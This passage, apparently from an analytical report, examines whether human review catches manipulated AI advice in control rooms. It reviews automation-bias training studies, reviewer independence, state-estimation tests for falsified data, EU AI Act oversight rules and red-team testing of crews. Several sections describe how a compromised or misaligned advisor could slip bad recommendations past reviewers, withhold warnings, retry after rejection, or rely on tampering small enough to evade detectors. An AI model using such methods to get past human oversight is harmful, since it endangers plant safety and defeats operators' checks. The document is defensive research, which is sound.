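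The best briefing took only a few minutes and reduced the share of wrong directives that students followed by a third, which makes it worthwhile. Students still followed more than two in five wrong directives, however. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", which is true if preventing it means eliminating it.

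A more recent trial found a smaller benefit. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as personnel managers. For each of two jobs, they chose five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers had planted three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. The first screen showed the ratings and a few keywords from each CV, and participants had to open an applicant's page to discover an error.

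Some participants read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all relevant information before deciding. For the first job, they opened an average of 15 pages of details about the applicants, compared with 8 in a group that received only basic instructions. For the second job, they spent more time reading transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, 32 seconds compared with 15. But the transcripts did not contain the planted errors, so the warning led people to do some of their extra checking in the wrong place. Most other measures of checking did not differ significantly between the groups.

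The warning did not improve their choices. Of the five suitable applicants for each job, the warned group picked an average of 4.4 both times, and the group with basic instructions picked 4.1 and 4.5. Yet warned participants rated the quality of their own decisions significantly higher, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.7, so a company that evaluated this briefing with a questionnaire would have concluded that it worked.

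The task may have been too easy to reveal an improvement, since every group averaged more than four out of five. Participants who checked more chose better, but this correlation may only mean that careful people do both. Kupfer and colleagues also recommend showing less condensed data, such as three separate ratings instead of one overall score, but their own evidence for this is thin. Participants spent longer on the first screen when it showed three ratings, but they also had more to read, and neither their other checks nor their choices changed.

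General lessons about AI may not be enough for professionals either. The newsletter AI-Rx describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to spot their errors, diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers deliberately put errors in the advice on three of the cases. The newsletter concludes that the training does not prevent automation bias. However, all 44 had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

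### Reminders of responsibility

Human-in-the-loop review relies on people taking care over decisions they have to answer for. Experiments testing this assumption have had mixed results. Kupfer and colleagues cite a 2000 flight simulation by Skitka and others, in which people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among students who were accountable for their performance.

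Airline pilots did not respond in the same way when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make some of them accountable in the 1998 experiment described in *Automation Bias*. Pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors, but the attempt to make pilots accountable made no significant difference. In the hiring task, one group read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. Afterwards, they reported a stronger sense of responsibility than the others, but they did not check significantly more or choose better applicants than the group with basic instructions.

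Kupfer and colleagues suggest that accountability helps when people must answer for how they decide, but not when they must answer for the result. This doesn't fit the evidence well. Their own participants expected to explain their reasons, which concerns how they decided. The people in the flight simulation improved when they had to answer for accuracy, which is a result.

They also suggest, more convincingly, that a reminder may add little because people in an experiment already expect to be evaluated. Pilots have even more reason to feel accountable without a reminder, and so do licensed operators, who answer to an employer and a regulator. The students in the older experiments probably had more room to become careful.

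Giving people a duty to check also doesn't show them what might be wrong. This could explain why Skitka's "must verify" briefing had less effect than the one that described the errors, and why the legal reminder had less effect than the warning about system errors. The hiring experiment is weak support for this, because it compared each message with the basic instructions and not with the other messages. In a control room, accountability could even make operators more likely to follow a manipulated advisor. If management has approved the advisor, an operator may find it easier to defend following its advice than overruling it.

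### Teaching controllers to recognise attacks

*Fake Aircraft, Real Threats* (Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues, 2026) describes a half-day course meant to teach air traffic controllers to recognise falsified data. Modern aircraft broadcast their position, height and speed, and an attacker can send false broadcasts. Eight Swedish controllers, with an average of 18 years in the job, took the course at the control centre in Malmö. They used a simulator with six kinds of attack, in which an aircraft might ignore instructions, report a false height and speed, stop in mid-air, send a false emergency code, turn without a command or appear twice.

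After a practice run, the controllers heard a short briefing on the attacks and worked for 25 minutes. They then watched an animated video showing how the attacks would look in the simulator and worked for another 25 minutes. The average score rose from −390.9 to −198.5. Seven of the eight controllers improved, and the change was statistically significant, but nobody scored above zero in either run.

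The negative scores look worse than they are. A correct report within a minute earned 100 points, a slower one earned less, and a miss or a wrong report cost 100. The researchers then adjusted for difficulty. If the controllers detected a share *r* of one kind of attack, the reward was multiplied by 1 − *r* and the penalty by *r*. Assuming that *r* comes from the same answers, a group that reported every attack it noticed within a minute and made no wrong reports would average

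*r* × 100(1 − *r*) − (1 − *r*) × 100*r* = 0

points per attack, however many attacks it noticed. Slow or wrong reports push the average below zero. A negative score therefore doesn't mean that the controllers missed most of the attacks.

The size of the scores is more worrying. Hagl and colleagues divided each total by the number of attacks, and the penalty for missing an attack is at most 100 points. Unless the published description of the scoring is incomplete, an average of −391 would require about three wrong reports per attack that either flagged ordinary aircraft or named the wrong kind of attack. The improvement could then come mostly from fewer wrong reports rather than more detected attacks, but Hagl and colleagues do not give separate figures for the two.

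No control group repeated the exercise without the video, so the effects of practice and teaching cannot be separated. The three controllers who improved by more than 300 points were among those who had done worst before. Some of that improvement would be expected without any learning, because an unusually bad run tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The attacks also occurred at random, so one run may have been harder than the other.

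The controllers' confidence that they had identified the right aircraft rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 4, but with so few people the increase was not statistically significant. Their worry fell significantly, which is not evidence of better detection, though it would be welcome in a stressful job. Three of the eight controllers doubted that the course had made them more aware of attacks or better at responding to them. One said that it is difficult to stay vigilant at work for something that almost never happens. Another said that the simulator lacked the tools that the real control room has for telling a pilot's error from an attack.

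The course covered false data rather than false advice. It also told the controllers exactly which attacks to expect and then tested them on those. Given what happened to the students who had practised only with missed alarms, it is risky to assume that the controllers would recognise a kind of attack the course had not covered.

### How long the effects last and what suspicion costs

Most of these trials tested people within hours of the training. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier account of the experiment with one early failure, reports that the extra checking lasted through four half-hour blocks. The attention account suggests that skipping checks gradually becomes a habit. If so, the benefit of a training exercise should fade during a long run of good advice, but two hours is too short to show how quickly. In the experiment with a one-week gap,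 the differences in trust produced by the training disappeared during the three-hour test.

Operators would therefore probably need to repeat the exercise, which is feasible for those who return to a simulator regularly. Kupfer and colleagues suggest planting errors in the live system and pointing them out when users overlook them. That may suit a hiring dashboard, but a control-room operator might act on the planted advice before anyone could intervene. Crews could also learn to treat a real attack as another drill.

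Training that makes people more suspicious could lead them to reject good advice. Suppose an advisor gives 1,000 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and a course cuts the share of wrong ones that operators follow from 40% to 20%, which prevents two errors. If the course also makes operators reject another 5% of the good recommendations, they reject about 50 more of them. The course is then worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation does at least 25 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That could easily be true for a reactor, but perhaps not for a congestion tool.

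The evidence on this drawback is limited but mildly reassuring. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, people who had seen the aid fail opened more of the necessary readings without taking significantly longer to decide. The warned participants in the hiring task chose as many suitable applicants as the others, so people can evidently check more without rejecting more. The danger is greater when a warning gives people nothing to check, as when three of the pilots near Munich turned too early after a false warning of a cyberattack. Hagl and colleagues did not assess how well the controllers managed the traffic while they looked for attacks, so any effect of their vigilance on that work is unknown.

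### AI in the training simulator

Nuclear simulators would be a natural place for operators to practice responding to bad advice, and two companies plan to add AI to them. In October 2026, Nuclearn, the startup whose software searches plant records, and GSE Solutions, which makes nuclear training simulators, announced that they would combine their products. According to Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*, instructors will be able to write scenarios in ordinary language, generate summaries of trainees' performance, and build quizzes that adapt to each trainee. The AI will also explain the plant's physics during sessions.

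The announced functions do not include practice with wrong AI advice. Instructors could perhaps write such a scenario if the simulator included an AI advisor. The Berlin experiments suggest that instructors should vary the kind of failure and show the crew afterwards which reading contradicted the advice. The automated summary would also have to record whether the crew checked that reading, because a crew that follows good advice without checking can look as competent as one that checks.

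Without such exercises, the AI could make trainees more trusting, because they would get used to its correct explanations and never see it fail. Nuclearn also plans to use simulator data to build decision support for operators. If one model both taught the crew and advised them on shift, someone who tampered with it could teach the crew a false idea of how the plant behaves and later give them advice consistent with that idea.

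## How much protection human review adds

Better displays and training may help operators catch more bad advice, but a company still has to decide how much a plant's safety can depend on the person who approves each recommendation. Safety engineers usually treat a safeguard as a barrier with a failure rate. For human-in-the-loop review, the relevant failure rate is the share of manipulated recommendations that operators carry out.

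### One reviewer, then two

Suppose an AI advisor makes 1,000 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and operators follow wrong advice 75% of the time, the follow rate for the automated checklist in the flight simulation. A manipulated recommendation then succeeds three times in four, and operators take 7.5 bad actions on average. If they also follow all the good advice, 99.25% of outcomes look fine, compared with 99% if there were no review. A manager who looked only at outcomes could hardly tell whether the review was working.

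If a second reviewer catches 60% of wrong recommendations, including 60% of those the first operator misses, the probability that a manipulated recommendation gets through falls to 0.75 × 0.4 = 30%. But if the second reviewer relies on the same AI summary as the first, they may approve nearly everything the first approved, and the probability may stay near 75%.

There are also cases in between. The second reviewer might catch 60% of all wrong recommendations, but only because that 60% includes every error the first operator would have caught anyway. The second check then adds 35 percentage points to the first operator's 25, and 40% of the bad advice gets through. In general,

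P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

A company that tests its reviewers separately never learns the last term.

Real follow rates vary by task, from about 8% among the cadets who identified aircraft to 75% with the checklist. They can also vary with the machine. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people checked matches made by face recognition systems. Their ability to spot false matches varied significantly between algorithms, even when the algorithms performed about equally well. Stricter settings, which reduce false matches, made human oversight less effective, probably because the remaining errors involved people who looked very alike. Similarly, software that filters out absurd recommendations would leave operators with the plausible ones. A company would therefore have to measure the follow rate again after changing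 the advisor or its filters.

All these percentages are for a single attempt. If operators reject bad advice without reporting it, the advisor can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%. So when operators reject a bad recommendation, someone also has to find out why the advisor made it.

Review also can't catch what never reaches the reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) puts the share of AI agents' activity that reaches dedicated human safety review at less than 0.01%. It proposes measuring "end-to-end detection efficacy", which counts gaps in monitoring as well as failures by AI monitors and human reviewers. In a control room, the gap would be warnings that the advisor withholds. If one in five manipulations is a withheld warning, two reviewers who together catch 70% of bad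 recommendations catch only 0.8 × 70% = 56% of all manipulations.

### What other barriers share with the advisor

A second operator usually has the same screens and training as the first, and perhaps the same AI summary. That may be one reason pairs of students did no better than individuals in Skitka's experiment. The second operator would be more independent if they diagnosed the fault from the instruments before seeing the advice or hearing their colleague's opinion. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI in software security, suggests tracking how often reviewers record a judgement before seeing the machine's, and how often the two judgements differ.

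The same paper argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing. This test is too strict for an advisor that is rarely wrong. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, an operator who receives 300 has a 74% chance of seeing no errors and therefore having nothing to override.

Written procedures are largely independent of the advisor, because engineers wrote them before the upset and the advisor can't change the text. The Sandia crew turned to them when some of its displays were false. Much of this independence is lost if the crew asks the advisor which procedure applies, or if a computerised procedure fills in readings from the advisor's database. Grid operators also have fewer written procedures to rely on.

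A field worker who reads a local gauge uses neither the advisor nor its data. But the operator decides where to send the worker and what to ask, and the advisor can influence both. "What does the gauge on tank 3 read?" is a safer question than "Can you confirm that tank 3 is normal?", because it doesn't pass on the advisor's diagnosis. The main drawback is that the worker may need ten minutes to reach the gauge.

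Automatic protection can be the most independent barrier, provided it has its own sensors and logic. It works even when everyone in the room believes the advisor. But bad advice can do harm without triggering it, for example by leaving a grid with no spare capacity for the next failure. Protection can also spread the damage. In the 2003 blackout, relays disconnected overloaded lines to protect them, which pushed the power onto other lines. Operators can bypass some protection functions for maintenance, so a company should not let an AI advisor recommend a bypass without a separate engineering review.

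The remaining option is to limit what a recommendation may change. Software could block any recommendation that moves a temperature setting by more than two degrees or opens more than one switch at a time. This would reduce the damage from a successful attack but not the chance that an attack succeeds. Suppose a manipulated recommendation would cause €500,000 of damage. With one operator and a 75% follow rate, the expected loss per attempt is €375,000. An independent second check reduces that to €150,000. If a limit keeps the damage to €50,000, the expected loss is €37,500, even without the second check.

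These figures are invented, and few real limits would reduce the damage so neatly. Ten changes of two degrees add up to twenty, so the software would also have to limit the total change. It would need its own measurements, because a limit calculated from falsified readings could allow a dangerous action. Operators would need a way to exceed the limit in a real emergency, and a persuasive advisor could try to talk them into using it.

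### Testing the data for tampering

A company can also test the data before it reaches the advisor. Grid control centres already do something like this with state estimation, a calculation that finds the grid state that best fits all the measurements. If 100 megawatts flow into a substation and the meters on the outgoing lines show 60 and 55, at least one reading must be wrong. The software compares each measurement *z* with the value *ẑ* that the estimated state predicts, and adds up the differences relative to the meter's usual error *σ*:

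*J* = Σ ((*z* − *ẑ*) / *σ*)²

A large *J* indicates bad data. The test works well against a broken meter, but it can miss false readings that are consistent with one another. It also has to tolerate small errors, because no meter is perfect.

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) cites a finding by Zheng and others that state estimation can't detect changes of up to 10%. If that holds for line readings, a line at 105% of its limit could appear to be at about 95%. Operators who checked the advice against a screen showing the same data would see no overload.

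Tjhay and colleagues use this 10% as the upper limit in simulations of deliberate tampering, in which the AI receives altered measurements while the simulated grid stays the same. They measure how often the recommendation changes, how different the new action is, and how long the grid survives. They also identify the measurements that most often change the recommendation when altered. A company could use these results to decide which meters to protect best and which readings to confirm another way.

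If an attacker alters only the advisor's copy of the data, comparing it with the original measurements should reveal the change. The comparison has to run outside the advisor and get the originals by a separate path. If the attacker has falsified the readings at the instruments, both copies will agree. For that case, engineers have proposed that the control system make small random adjustments to the process and check whether the sensor readings change as expected. A recording of normal operation, like the one that hid the damage at Natanz, would not show the effects of those adjustments.

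False alarms limit how useful any such detector can be. Tjhay and colleagues assume that a grid operator looks at the network every five minutes, which makes 288 checks a day. A detector that gives a false alarm on 1% of those checks would interrupt the operator about three times a day, perhaps for years before a real attack. At 0.01%, the operator would get one false alarm every five weeks, which seems tolerable, but a less sensitive detector would probably miss more tampering.

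Data tests also don't protect against an advisor that gives bad advice based on accurate data. A digital signature can show that the model is the version the company approved, but not that this version is sound. The company would still have to test the recommended action.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit rule on human review. Under Article 14, providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets people understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. To address automation bias, overseers must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The Act requires two people to separately confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance,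 and it allows exceptions to that requirement.

These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, includes critical infrastructure among the uses with the 2027 date.

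Even then, Article 14 may not apply to some AI advisors. The infrastructure category in Annex III covers safety components, for instance in the supply of electricity. Tjhay and colleagues treat congestion management as high-risk, but a company might argue that a tool that only suggests switching plans is not a safety component.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the clause on automation bias because it places the duty to make people aware of the bias on the provider, who designs the system. The bias arises at the company that uses the system and partly depends on working conditions there, but that company's duty, under another article, is to assign competent people to oversight. The clause also requires only that people can remain aware of the bias, not that anyone reduce it.

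The training experiments support this last criticism. A provider could meet an awareness requirement with a briefing like the best one in Skitka's experiment, which left much of the problem in place.

Laux and Ruschemeier also think the clause will be hard to enforce, because proving that automation bias occurred often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. That is a serious problem in hiring or public administration, where people may disagree about the right answer, but less so in a control-room simulator, where instructors choose the fault and know which actions would make it worse.

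Technical standards could make the clause testable. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that these standards refer to the latest research on automation bias. But according to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two forms these standards could take. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether overseers have heard about their tendency to trust AI too much and whether there is a stop button. Or the company could test whether its overseers detect bad output and intervene. Checklists take little effort, but oversight that doesn't work can pass them. Tests give better evidence, but they need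 experts, their results may not apply to another workplace, and a company may have to repeat them when the software or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, and warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

The AI Act deals with attacks separately, in Article 15. As Tjhay and colleagues quote it, that article requires measures against manipulated training data and against inputs designed to make a model make mistakes. These measures concern the AI system, so a provider could satisfy them without finding out whether a person would notice an attack that got through.

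NERC, the body that sets mandatory reliability standards for the North American power grid, has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC describes a surge of new AI products at a time when the power system is becoming more complex. The white paper can inform grid companies and future standards, but it is not binding.

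*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives the most practical advice for control rooms. It comes from nine government agencies in seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), and covers the computers and devices that run physical equipment. It warns that people who rely too much on AI can miss safety information when the AI misses it, and can lose the skills to run equipment by hand. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

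CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, such as vibration or voltage readings, or their own senses. They also recommend keeping a person in the loop, setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and attacking the AI system in tests to find weaknesses. These measures would make several barriers more independent. However, the guidance is voluntary. The agencies tell companies to understand the AI's error rates, and they list detecting AI errors as a benefit of human oversight, but they don't ask companies to measure how many errors people detect.

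None of these texts requires a company to show what share of bad recommendations its operators catch. A company could train its staff, install a stop button and log every approval without knowing whether its operators follow 5% or 75% of the bad ones.

### Testing review as a security control

Several papers from 2026 argue that companies should find out how much protection human review adds. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements where a person formally reviews the AI's output but can't exercise independent judgement. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority they need, and whether the organisation protects them when they object.

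In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into a company's computers to find weaknesses before an attacker does. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) argue in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* that this is too narrow for AI, because an attacker can sometimes make a system work against its purpose without breaking into anything. They would therefore also count a test attack as successful if it led the AI to mislead a person into a harmful decision. They regard human review as a security control that companies should test, and argue that its strength depends on independent evidence, workload and time pressure.

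The definition requires an adversary with a realistic way to influence the system, so it fits a compromised advisor better than a misaligned one, though the difference hardly matters when testing the crew.

Airport security shows that regular testing is possible. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, the US Transportation Security Administration projects fake weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images and measures how often the screeners spot them. Planting bad advice in a working control room would be too dangerous, but many operators already train in simulators.

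An operating company could begin by defining failure precisely, as Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend. An instructor can observe whether "the crew carries out a switching action that overloads a second line", but "the crew makes a poor decision" is too vague. The company would then run comparable upsets under four conditions.

| Advice | Instruments | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|
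| None | Accurate | How often crews make the harmful error on their own |
| Good | Accurate | How much the advisor helps, and how often crews reject good advice |
| Manipulated | Accurate | How often crews follow advice that the instruments contradict |
| Manipulated | Falsified to agree with the advice | Whether crews look for independent information |

The manipulated advice should come after a long run of good advice and include a plausible explanation. If the real advisor can converse, the manipulated one should also answer the crew's objections. Crews should know that some sessions may test their response to bad advice, but not which ones. The company would record the final action, what each person checked, when somebody first voiced a doubt, and whether anyone reported the advisor afterwards. It would also ask the crew what the contradictory reading had shown, as Manzey and colleagues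 did.

The test should also vary workload. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends mixing known bad outputs into those that people are asked to approve, then comparing the share reviewers catch under a normal workload with the share they catch given ample time. If crews catch 80% of the bad advice when they have an hour but 30% during a simulated upset, more time or staff would probably help. If they catch 30% in both cases, the company needs better displays of the evidence or an independent check.

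The hardest practical problem is the small number of crews. If a plant's six crews each face one manipulated recommendation and all reject it, the true follow rate could still be as high as 39%, because at that rate there would be a 0.61⁶ ≈ 5% chance of six rejections in a row. With 20 crews and no failures, the upper limit is about 14%, and lowering it to 5% takes about 60 crews. Testing the same crew repeatedly doesn't help, since people who have just caught one error check more carefully. Companies with similar control rooms would have to pool their results.

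A good score also applies only to the kinds of bad advice in the test. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that planted errors do not measure how well people detect errors nobody thought to plant. A team that did not design the advisor or the training should therefore choose the scenarios and change them from one round to the next. Allahbakhsh and colleagues add that a test in which no attack succeeds does not prove that a system is secure in general.

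Even a rough result would help a company decide what the advisor may recommend. If most crews catch bad switching advice but follow false claims that a sensor is faulty, one person's approval may be enough for switching, but claims about faulty sensors should need a report from the field. The company would have to repeat the test after every major update to the model, because the old follow rate was measured with a different advisor.
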